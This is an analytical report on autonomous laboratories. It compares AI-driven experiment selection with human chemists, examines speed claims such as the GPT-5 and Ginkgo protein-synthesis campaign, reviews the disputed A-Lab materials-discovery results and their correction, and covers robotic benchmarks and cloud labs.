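The best-known comparison with experts is a game that Shields and colleagues published in 2021. Players tried to find the conditions that gave the highest yield in a palladium-catalysed reaction, using results the researchers had already measured. Each player chose five experiments per "workday" and had 20 workdays, according to *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025). Fifty expert chemists and engineers played once each, and a Bayesian optimiser played 50 times.

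The experts did better at first, with yields 15% higher after five experiments. By the 15th experiment, the optimiser had overtaken them on average. It consistently reached yields above 99%, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the experts found. The optimiser's advantage therefore depended on the length of the search, and a chemist who could run only five experiments would have done better to rely on experience.

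More recent comparisons give mixed results. In *ChemBOMAS* (2025), a system combining language models with Bayesian optimisation reached a 96% yield in the laboratory, compared with 15% for a chemist who varied one factor at a time. That method easily misses good combinations, so we can infer little from the gap about what a skilled chemist could achieve. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* reports an advantage over experimentalist-guided methods on a difficult nickel-catalysed reaction. In a separate drug-manufacturing project, the same approach found better conditions in four weeks than an earlier campaign had found in six months. The machines ran many reactions at once, so better selection can explain only part of that difference.

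In the Liverpool catalyst experiment that Möller and colleagues describe, by contrast, the chemists outperformed the language model. The experiment had 25 variables, which should have favoured an algorithm according to the reasoning behind the acceleration factor. But almost all the benchmarks in the review used Bayesian optimisers, which are a different kind of algorithm from a language model.

It is not yet clear whether better reasoning or better selection saves more experiments. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) compared leading language models with Bayesian optimisation on six sets of recorded reaction data. The language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single goal, but lost on the one that required a trade-off between two goals. On one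 of the easier datasets, random choice typically came close to the best possible result, so there were almost no experiments for either method to save. Gupta and colleagues found that classical methods consistently beat language-model agents on other tasks. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and MacKnight and colleagues say that direct comparisons with human experts remain scarce.

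### Predicting results in advance

If a model could predict results reliably, scientists could skip many experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well language models predict experiments that run entirely on a computer. Language models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, and five models then predicted how much each change would help or hurt. The best of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

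That is accurate enough to save a lot of work. If the results follow a bell curve, running only the model's top-ranked idea out of 100 would gain about as much, on average, as running 16 random ideas and keeping the best. The test was probably easier than real research, because the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse. The models also underestimated large effects, which are often the results a researcher most wants to find.

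Physical experiments are harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers that appeared after March 2025. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since had several successors, which may do better.

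The experts, however, could tell which results were predictable. Their accuracy rose from about 5% when they thought an experiment was essential to about 80% when they considered the outcome most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the result. An expert could therefore skip some experiments at modest risk, but a laboratory relying on those models would not know which ones it could safely skip.

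## How much faster are autonomous labs than people?

Published comparisons put autonomous labs at roughly 36 to 100 times faster than human researchers, but some count experiments while others count rounds of learning or the information gained. In the best-documented case, machines tested far more mixtures per month than a team working by hand probably had, but the team completed seven times as many rounds of learning.

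That result is possible because throughput differs from cycle time, the time from designing an experiment to having a result that can inform the next one. A laboratory that tests 1,000 mixtures in one monthly batch has higher throughput than one that tests ten a day, or about 300 a month. But the laboratory running daily tests can change its plan 30 times a month instead of once.

### What a fair comparison must include

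*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) lists seven things researchers should report about a self-driving laboratory: its degree of autonomy, how long it can run, its throughput, its precision, the materials it uses, the range of conditions it can reach and how efficiently it searches that range.

Some researchers want labs to report two figures for throughput, one theoretical and one demonstrated. Their own droplet reactor could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed, but it took about 100 an hour during the slower reactions they were studying. A speed claim based on the theoretical figure would have been about 12 times the actual rate for that work.

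Running time should also be reported both with and without human help. The droplet reactor could run for a month without stopping for cleaning, but one ingredient went bad within two days and someone had to make more. Volk and Abolhasani therefore give its demonstrated lifetime as two days unassisted and up to a month with help. The difference gives a rough idea of how much labour a laboratory needs.

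Precision affects speed because noisy measurements have to be repeated. If the errors are random, the error in an average falls with the square root of the number of replicates, so a machine with twice the noise needs four times as many replicates for the same precision. Volk and Abolhasani recommend measuring the noise by repeating one condition with randomly chosen conditions in between, since repeating the same sample back to back can give a misleading result. In their simulations, added noise slowed the search for the best conditions, and they warn that high throughput often cannot make up for it.

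None of the seven metrics covers the time people spend building a laboratory and getting it to work, though a comparison with a chemist at an ordinary bench should include it. Pauses during a campaign also affect the comparison. RoboChem-Flex worked for only 34 of its campaign's 128 hours, so leaving out the pauses makes its speed look almost four times higher.

Few papers report enough information to compare the speed of autonomous labs with that of people. Of the 17 studies that Volk and Abolhasani surveyed, 71% gave no data on precision and 65% did not compare their experiment-selection algorithm with any alternative. *Return on Experiment* (2026) adds that the usual measures do not show how much knowledge a laboratory produces for the resources it uses. For example, a robot could raise its throughput by running thousands of nearly identical experiments that yield very little new information.

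### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. OpenAI supplied the language model, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran the experiments in its cloud lab in Boston. The team aimed to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a test tube using lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, instead of living cells. The lysate needs DNA that encodes the protein, plus salts, energy sources and other reagents. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate the amount from the brightness.

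GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held four replicates each of 78 mixtures, and the remaining wells held controls and samples of known concentration. A program rejected any design that the machines could not carry out. Robots then dispensed the liquids, kept the plates at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and measured the fluorescence. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors.

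GPT-5 designed the first round of 146 plates without any earlier results. On some plates, the standard deviation across identical wells was more than 40% of the average reading. Ginkgo's staff diluted several stock solutions so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others to stop ingredients from settling out. These changes reduced the typical variation to 17%. Without them, the laboratory would have needed at least 5.5 times as many replicates to reach the same precision, so this manual work improved precision as much as a large increase in throughput would have.

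People changed the system again during the campaign. They bought some of the reagents GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round they switched to a new plasmid, the ring of DNA that carries the protein's gene, and improved how they made the lysate. For the fourth round they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper by the holders of the existing cost record. Costs fell and protein production rose sharply in that round. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that so many changes at once make it hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed.

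GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients of the record-holding recipe, including ribose, before it saw that paper. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the record, told *Scientific American* that the result was "a pretty big deal". According to *R&D World*, he also told *Nature* that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was hard to know how much his group's published work had helped.

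The best recipe produced protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the earlier record, a reduction of 40%. Its titre, the amount of protein per litre, was 27% higher, at 3.04 grams compared with 2.39. These figures need some care:

- Smith and colleagues took the $698 and the 2.39 grams from the earlier paper, whose authors had used their own lysate. Part of the 27% may therefore reflect a better lysate and not a better recipe.
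- The robots added the same amounts of lysate and DNA to every well, and both amounts were smaller than in the earlier recipe. At the earlier recipe's spending on lysate and DNA per litre, the new one would have cost about $530 per gram. The remaining $108 of the saving came from quantities that GPT-5 did not choose.
- The headline results come from tests that people carried out by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. In the robots' plates, the cheapest recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre. Of the six finalists, the one with the highest titre in plates came fifth in tubes, so the fast test was only a rough guide to the result that mattered.

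### Comparison with a campaign run by hand

Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) reported the earlier record in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*. They also used software, including an active-learning program, to design many of their mixtures, but people carried out the experiments. The comparison is therefore mainly between robotic and manual laboratory work.

Any estimate of the robots' speed depends first on how many mixtures they tested, and Smith and colleagues give two totals. They report 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures in their results section, but more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in their discussion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger figures. The larger total may include repeats and test plates from outside the six rounds, but Smith and colleagues do not explain the difference. The smaller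 total is better documented because the plate counts for the individual rounds add up to exactly 480, although the mixtures listed for each round add up to only 28,008.

| | Olsen and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixtures tested | 1,231 | 29,527 |
| Replicates of each | 3 | 4 |
| Rounds | 43, some in parallel | 6 |
| Average mixtures per round | 29 | 4,921 |
| Reagent cost per gram of protein | $339 to $60 | $60 to $26 |
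| Protein per litre, in tubes | 1.11 g to 2.39 g | 2.39 g to 3.04 g |

The starting values for Olsen and colleagues are those of the best earlier recipes they tested, one for cost and another for titre.

The robots tested 24 times as many mixtures in total as the manual campaign, averaging 4,921 a month. The ratio per month depends on how long the manual campaign lasted, but Olsen and colleagues report only its laboratory time, about 175 hours. If its 43 rounds were done at one per working day, it lasted about two months, and the robots tested about eight times as many mixtures per month. If it lasted four months, they tested about 16 times as many.

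Olsen and colleagues tested about seven mixtures per hour during their 175 hours of laboratory work. At that rate, testing 29,527 mixtures would take one person 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Four people could do it in six months. The robots' advantage therefore looks much smaller than 16-fold when measured in working hours instead of calendar time, because the researchers in the manual campaign evidently spent most of their time on other things. It is also unclear how much labour the robots saved, because Smith and colleagues credit eight people with preparing and loading materials and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely, but do not give their hours.

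OpenAI says an autonomous lab can run thousands of reactions where people could manage a few dozen, which implies a ratio of around 100. The ratios calculated from these two campaigns are both far lower.

The larger campaign achieved the smaller gain. Olsen and colleagues used 1,231 mixtures to reduce the reagent cost by a factor of 5.7 compared with the cheapest earlier recipe. GPT-5 used 29,527 to reduce it by a further factor of 2.3. GPT-5 started with a harder problem, so its smaller gain does not mean that it searched less well. Reagents made up only 9% of the total cost of the record-holding recipe, and the aim of the GPT-5 campaign was to reduce the total. Improvements also tend to get harder to find as a recipe gets better.

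There is stronger evidence that the manual campaign's recipe works in other labs and for other proteins. Two other institutions obtained titres within about 9% of the original, and the team used the recipe to make all 15 therapeutic proteins they tried, though some needed adjusted conditions. Smith and colleagues tried one of their recipes on 12 other proteins. Six were visible in a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

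### Why one round took a month

Six incubations of 20 hours add up to 120 hours, less than 3% of the six months. If the biology had been the only constraint, the laboratory could have completed a round almost every day.

Much of the delay probably came from preparation. After the first round, staff reworked the stock solutions, tested them by hand, and then had to order new reagents. Before the fourth round, they made a new plasmid, had an outside company produce the DNA in bulk, and prepared better lysate. Making lysate involves growing bacteria overnight, fermenting a larger culture, and then washing, freezing and breaking the cells. The first three rounds took about four months altogether, and the last three took two months. Throughput rose from about 3,200 mixtures a month to 7,600.

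The size of the batches added to the wait. Each round had 32 to 146 plates, and each plate needed its own set of source liquids. GPT-5 could not use the full results of a round until the machines had processed every plate. Ginkgo's laboratory also serves other users, and at busy times plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20.

Most of these causes are not biological, so better planning, spare capacity and ready supplies of DNA and lysate could bring the cycle time down from a month towards a day without speeding up the reaction. A better language model would have helped much less, unless it could also have avoided the reagent problems.

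### Speed claims from other laboratories

In a 2020 search for mixtures that produce hydrogen, the Liverpool group's mobile robot carried out 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day. The best mixture was six times as active as the ones it started with. This sixfold improvement doesn't show how the robot compared with a chemist, though people sometimes quote it alongside speed-ups.

In the studies that Volk and Abolhasani surveyed, small flow reactors had higher throughput than pipetting robots. Nanowerk's *Researchers hit 'fast forward' on materials discovery with self-driving labs* (2025) reports a newer flow technique that collects at least ten times as much data as earlier techniques for self-driving laboratories. This figure compares the technique with other machines, so it doesn't measure a speed-up over people. The extra data may also be more measurements of the same reaction, which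 are less useful to a search than the same number of separate experiments.

Human Progress' *Self Driving Labs Are the New AI Asset* cites a comparison from Abolhasani's group, which used its self-driving laboratory to learn more about certain catalytic reactions in five days than researchers typically learn in six months, a ratio of about 36. The comparison is of information gained, so the ratio may reflect better choices of experiments as well as faster experiments. The six-month figure describes typical practice, which is weaker evidence than a timed comparison on the same reactions.

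The largest of these figures is for the A-Lab in Berkeley, whose claims about a 2023 campaign later needed correction. The lab now "iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher", according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The magazine does not attribute the estimate to Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the lab, or explain its basis.

Longer working hours could account for only a small part of a hundredfold advantage. A week has 168 hours and a full-time researcher works about 40 of them, so a machine that never stops works 4.2 times as long. The remaining factor of 24 would have to come from handling samples faster, processing many at once or deciding more quickly what to do next. The A-Lab sometimes stops, however. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the robots cannot always recover, and the system alerts a graduate student, who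 can check the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

Ceder sees a benefit of speed that these ratios don't measure. He says people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, while those who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions.

### When the gains multiply

An autonomous lab can save time both by needing fewer experiments and by running each one faster. It is tempting to multiply the two savings. The time a project spends on experiments is the number it needs multiplied by the average time for each, so if both fall independently:

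total speed-up = acceleration factor × throughput ratio

In the earlier example, random choice needs 120 experiments to reach a target and Bayesian optimisation needs 20, an acceleration factor of 6. At one experiment a day, random choice would take 120 days. If a robot completes four experiments a day, one after another, Bayesian optimisation takes five days, a speed-up of 24 (6 × 4).

The multiplication fails if the robot gains its throughput by running experiments at the same time. An optimiser with 20 experiments per batch has to choose all 20 before seeing any of their results. Its first batch is no better informed than random choice. If it needs three batches to reach the target, the figures are as follows:

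| Laboratory | Days with random choice | Days with the optimiser | Speed-up over random choice at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment a day | 120 | 20 | 6 |
| Four a day, in sequence | 30 | 5 | 24 |
| 20 at once, every day | 6 | 3 | 40 |
| 120 at once, every day | 1 | 1 | 120 |

Multiplying 6 by 20 would give a speed-up of 120 for the third laboratory, which is three times the correct figure. In the fourth laboratory, the optimiser adds no speed-up because random choice reaches the target in the first batch.

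The two ratios must also have the same baseline. Most acceleration factors compare an algorithm with random choice, while the throughput ratios above compare a robot with people, who choose better than at random. An acceleration factor from a replay of clean data may not hold on a fast machine with noisy readings, and any extra replicates reduce throughput. Neither ratio applies to the weeks that people spend preparing materials between rounds.

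Multiplying the Ginkgo campaign's throughput ratio of 16 by the median acceleration factor of 6 would not give a valid estimate of its overall speedup, even though the result, 96, is close to the hundredfold figure for the A-Lab. GPT-5 chose thousands of mixtures at a time, and Smith and colleagues did not test another selection method on the same problem, so the campaign has no acceleration factor of its own. The ratio of 16 is also uncertain because it is based on the assumption that the manual campaign took four months.

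## How often do autonomous labs fail or misread their results?

The A-Lab in Berkeley has the fullest public record of an autonomous lab's mistakes. Its machines had a fault rate of about 4%. Its software reported making 40 compounds, but the lab's scientists could confirm 36 when they rechecked the data by hand. The lab became famous for the claim that dozens of its compounds were new to science, but that claim did not hold up.

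These figures describe different failures. A machine can stop or mishandle a sample, a measurement can be noisy, and software can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound measurement. When a robot drops a crucible, the lab gets an alert and loses a few hours. Noise shows up when somebody repeats the experiment. A misreading does the most damage if nobody checks for it, because it triggers no alert and a repeat produces the same data, which the same software misreads in the same way. The lab then plans its next experiments around a false result, and after publication other people do too.

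### The A-Lab's 2023 campaign

The lab set out to make 58 inorganic compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes for each compound. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. The software counted a compound as made if it accounted for more than half of the product. Otherwise an algorithm suggested another recipe.

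Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab tested 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 41 of its 58 target materials, or 71%. To their knowledge, 52 of the targets were materials that nobody had reported making before.

Everything rested on the X-ray scans. Atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers, and X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles. Bragg's law gives the angle:

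λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. For layers 4.20 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and a standard laboratory wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, sin θ is 0.183 and θ is 10.6°. Instruments plot twice that angle, so the scan shows a peak at about 21.1°.

A crystal contains many sets of layers, and each can produce a peak. The positions of the peaks reveal the spacing between layers, while their heights depend on which atoms sit where. To identify a powder, chemists compare its peaks with those of known compounds. They then use Rietveld refinement, in which a computer calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjusts the details of the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match doesn't prove the structure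 is right, because different structures can give almost identical patterns, so chemists also have to check whether a known compound, or a mixture of them, would fit the peaks equally well.

The A-Lab automated this work. A neural network trained on simulated patterns identified the likely compounds, and a second program did the refinement. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. They then used it in the campaign on targets spanning 33 elements.

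### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected publicly soon after the paper appeared, then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to re-examine the results in full. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, two of which had needed extra manual work. It found at least one problem with 35 of them.

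| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

The most common problem is that many of the predicted structures were ordered versions of disordered materials that chemists already knew. In an ordered compound each metal has its own positions in the crystal, while in a disordered one the metals are scattered at random over the same positions, as in an alloy. Calculations handle ordered crystals far more easily, and the predicted structures were all ordered.

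Magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how to tell an ordered compound from a disordered one. In the predicted structure, layers 4.20 ångströms apart contain both metals, and the layers halfway between contain only magnesium. X-ray reflections from the two kinds of layer partly cancel, leaving a small peak at 21.1°. If the metals are disordered, all the layers are the same on average, so the reflections cancel completely and the peak disappears. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. Its measured spacing was also about a quarter of the way from that of pure magnesium oxide to that of pure nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture of three magnesium atoms to one nickel atom, a kind of mixture chemists have studied for years.

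X-ray diffraction sometimes can hardly distinguish a predicted compound from a known one. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so swapping them barely changes the pattern. For a lead–tin–antimony oxide on the A-Lab's list, the predicted ordered structure and a disordered one known since the 1980s give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues argue that in such cases the known compound is the better explanation until some other measurement rules it out.

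They concluded that the campaign had discovered no new materials. They had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and do not call their own fits definitive. But a missing peak is hard to explain away, and the burden of proof lay with those claiming a discovery. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at "completely novice human level".

### The reply and the correction

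Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the lab, answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. In a post quoted by Chemistry World, he conceded, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement," and added that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published the formal correction, *Author Correction*, on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the original paper. They report that they re-analysed the scans by hand and that reviewers checked the new analysis. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. They say that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".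 This is a generous reading of the original paper, which had made a claim about whether anyone had reported the compounds before.

| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%), with 4 more inconclusive |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Title refers to | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |

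The number 36 appears in both the critique and the correction by coincidence, as they cover different sets of compounds and address different questions. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a target as made if the product contains either an ordered or a partly disordered version of it. By that standard the Mg₃NiO₄ sample would be a success, though it is not a discovery. Many samples also contain prominent by-products, according to the paper.

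The software's error rate therefore depends on what counts as an error. The team's own re-analysis found that at most four of the 40 reported successes (10%) failed to produce roughly the compound the lab was aiming for. The critics say every claim to have made a new compound was wrong. The software would not be solely responsible for those errors, because people chose the databases used to judge novelty, wrote the paper and reviewed it.

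The engineering results mostly survived the dispute. Robots carried out hundreds of solid-state reactions in 17 days, and recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 confirmed targets. The algorithm that revised failed recipes improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had started at zero. This is an impressive demonstration of automated synthesis, but many people had used it as evidence about the speed of discovery, and it is worth very little for that purpose. The original claim has also spread to a review article, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, which credits the lab with "41 new compounds".

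### Stoppages and human help

The A-Lab's mechanical record is easier to interpret. Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average exception rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half and 2,455 samples. Exceptions include a robot arm failing to pick up an object or machines failing to communicate with each other. If 3.9% is the share of samples affected, the 353 experiments of the 2023 campaign would have had about 14 exceptions, or nearly one a day. If 3.9% is instead the exception rate for each of the five tasks a sample goes through, about 18% of samples would have at least one exception.

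The rate fell over time as the team learned what could go wrong and programmed automatic responses. People can also repair one station while the others keep running, so an exception need not stop the whole lab. "Continuous operation" still required staff to load the powders and containers, refill them when they ran low and clean the sample holders by hand.

Most other published figures are for the longest run a lab has managed. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a robotic platform that performed titrations and weighed solids for up to eight hours without human intervention. The droplet reactor described earlier ran for two days. The average time between interventions would be more useful to a buyer, because a single good run is little guide to how often someone will have to intervene overnight.

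Noise depends on ordinary laboratory care as much as on robotics, as the reworked stock solutions in the Ginkgo campaign showed. Most of the studies Volk and Abolhasani surveyed included no data on noise.

Even less is known about how well labs detect faults and recover from them. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that would introduce faults on purpose and record whether the system contained them, how it recovered and when a person had to step in. The benchmark's logs would distinguish between bad decisions by the model, commands blocked by the safety system and equipment failures. The team has not yet run systematic tests on hardware.

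### Benchmarks for robotic laboratory agents

The A-Lab's arms follow programmed movements between fixed stations. A more flexible robot would look at the bench, decide what to do next and do it. *Labference* (2026) tests this ability in simulation, scoring what the robot chooses to do separately from how well it does it.

In the first task, a sample of unknown mass sits on a balance. The robot receives a target reading and has to reach it by adding one weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. If the target is 180 grams and the balance reads 170, the right choice is the 10-gram weight. The robot must then pick up the weight, place it on the pan and leave a stable reading within one gram of the target.

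| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

The first two systems are robot-control models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Each had trained on 180 demonstrations of the task. Picking a weight at random would be right in 25% of trials, so there is no sign that either model was using the balance reading. In some failures, the robot moved the weight without error but had chosen the wrong one. With the balance at 170 grams and a target of 180, for example, π0.5 added the 100-gram weight, and a lab that checked only whether the transfer had worked would have recorded a success.

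The system driven by a GPT model always chose correctly, and its failures came from dropping the weight. Ten trials are too few to estimate the completion rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Even 80% would be low for laboratory work. At that rate, a robot that could not recover from a failed step would complete a procedure of ten such steps about 11% of the time. The model also needed about 30 minutes of computation for 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused during the computation, but a real reaction would continue.

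These are early results from the easiest version of one task. The benchmark also includes loading a centrifuge and finding a tube again after somebody moves the rack, but neither has scores yet.

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, addresses an earlier step. It uses a group of language-model agents to turn a scientist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and checks them before the robot receives them. The developers tested 20 versions of the system, ten times each, on five experiments that ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis on several plates. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the final version's instructions loaded successfully every time for the first four experiments and had occasional problems on the fifth. The robot can load instructions successfully even if they describe the wrong experiment. The physical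 robot carried out two of the five experiments in full.

Giving the model a checklist for its self-checks made procedures more correct. Letting it check without one caught more errors in the amounts of chemicals, but sometimes added pointless steps, such as extra additions of water. An expert engineer working with AutoLabs got much better results than the system alone, but still missed some errors, including missing stirring commands and a stray delay that ruined a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the system's questions got worse results than the system did alone. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard unless the reviewer knows the equipment well.

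### Is manual work any better?

Human researchers also make many mistakes in the lab, so the standard an autonomous lab has to meet is far from perfect. In a 2016 *Nature* survey of 1,576 researchers, more than 70% said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment, and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. These figures are shares of researchers who had ever had such a failure, so they can't be compared with the A-Lab's 3.9%.

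A robot needs explicit instructions, so less of the method stays in a technician's head, and it can log every step. This may not make its results easier to reproduce in another lab, where the instruments, reagents and air are different. In the protein-synthesis work, the recipe that other institutions had reproduced came from the manual campaign.

A direct test would have robots and technicians run the same protocol many times and count the errors of each. The A-Lab's exception rate has no matching figure for human technicians. Interpretation can be partially compared, because people and software have read the same A-Lab scans, and the people did better. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that until AI systems can handle disorder, a knowledgeable human has to determine what the lab actually made.

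### When throughput outruns checking

That requirement becomes a bottleneck as labs speed up. Suppose an invented lab tests 100 materials a month, of which 20 work. Its software correctly identifies all 20 but also passes 5% of the 80 failures, which adds four false successes. The staff have time to check 24 results a month, so they check every reported success and catch all four mistakes. Suppose throughput then rises, while the number of staff stays the same and they choose which results to check at random.

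| Tests a month | Reported successes | False ones among them | Results checked | False successes nobody catches | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 40 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2,400 | 400 | 24 | 396 | 20 |

The software is equally accurate in the first and last rows, but a hundredfold increase in throughput has added nearly 400 undetected errors a month and no extra confirmed successes. The lab has many more real successes on its list, but it cannot distinguish them from the errors.

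The share of false successes rises if the extra materials tested are less promising, as they tend to be once a lab has tried the best candidates. If only 1% of 10,000 materials work, the software reports 100 real successes and 495 false ones, so 83% of its reported successes are false.

Staff could save time by checking only the results that the software marks as uncertain, provided that its uncertainty estimates are reliable. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics Laboratory?*, tested such estimates in a model that predicts droplet sizes. The model gave each prediction a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 91% of the time on held-out data from the same collection, but only 55% of the time on results from other publications, where the average error also doubled. The estimates were therefore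 less reliable on unfamiliar data, which is mostly what a lab looking for something new will encounter.

Machines can do some of the checking. Suppose the lab with 10,000 tests and 400 false successes checks all 2,400 reported successes with a second measurement. If that measurement also passes 5% of failures, but for unrelated reasons, only 20 false successes remain, and the lab has made 24% more measurements. It is hard, though, to find a second measurement whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Chemists normally back up an X-ray scan of a new compound by measuring which elements it contains and in what proportions. The ordered and disordered forms of Mg₃NiO₄ contain the same elements in the same proportions, so that test would also have missed the A-Lab's most common problem.

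## Can cloud labs and new robotic capacity keep up with AI?

Laboratory capacity is growing, but far more slowly than AI. A company with enough computer chips can start thousands more copies of a model within hours, whereas Carnegie Mellon University took about two and a half years to open one cloud lab after announcing it. Cloud labs get more out of their instruments by running day and night and serving many users. It is hard to judge how much they have added to research, because the best-known operators publish very little about how many experiments they complete or how long customers wait.

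### One order through a cloud lab

Emerald Cloud Lab runs biology and chemistry experiments for remote customers. Arias and Taylor, engineers at Carnegie Mellon who build tiny structures out of DNA, moved some of their work there and describe the experience in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*.

The customer posts samples to the lab, although DNA manufacturers can often send custom strands there directly. The customer then writes the protocol as code, in which each procedure is a command with its own settings. Other tools can prepare a protocol without coding. Emerald's chief executive says new users need about ten experiments before they find programming easier than doing the work by hand (Ireland, 2022, *What are Cloud Labs?*).

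Emerald's software queues the order based on which instruments are free, whether the reagents are in stock and what the samples require. A subscription buys a number of "threads", the processes a customer can run at the same time. The Guardian reported that Friday night is the busiest time of the week because scientists set up experiments to run over the weekend.

Machines do much of the work, but people carry materials between them. The Guardian's reporter, who toured the lab through a remote-controlled robot's camera, saw staff following on-screen instructions and loading instruments with samples and reagents. When a run ends, the software uploads the data along with a record of how the lab produced them.

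Some orders also require the lab to ship its products back to the customer. Arias and Taylor had to image their DNA structures with an atomic force microscope, which Emerald did not have, so the lab had to mail the structures to them. If the next design depends on the image, every round includes shipping time.

Emerald Cloud Lab's *Cloud Case* shows how much human labour a cloud lab still needs. In the first quarter of 2024, the start-up Pragma Bio sent 1,208 samples through Emerald's instruments, which separate a mixture and identify its components by mass. Pragma's staff spent 18 hours writing code, and Emerald's technicians spent about 578 hours on the work, or 29 minutes per sample. Emerald describes this as a 32-fold increase in what Pragma achieves per hour of its own staff's time, but most of the labour had moved to Emerald. The technicians' hours add up to slightly more than one full-time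 job for the quarter, so twice as many orders of this kind would probably need another technician.

Faults are harder to trace from a distance. Researchers at a bench constantly check their work without thinking about it, and Arias and Taylor only noticed how much they relied on those checks once they could no longer make them. They lost valuable samples to software errors and mishandling by operators. Often neither they nor Emerald's staff could find the cause of a problem, so they had to repeat the experiment many times, which used up more of the lab's capacity.

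### How one busy instrument delays an order

A laboratory instrument can do only one job or a few, whereas a program can run on any suitable computer. Arias and Taylor often found that Emerald had only one instrument for a particular procedure. A customer may therefore have to wait for an instrument even when the lab has plenty of spare capacity overall.

Queueing theory gives a sense of the delay. If orders arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the average time from placing an order to getting the result is:

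*T* = *S* / (1 − *u*)

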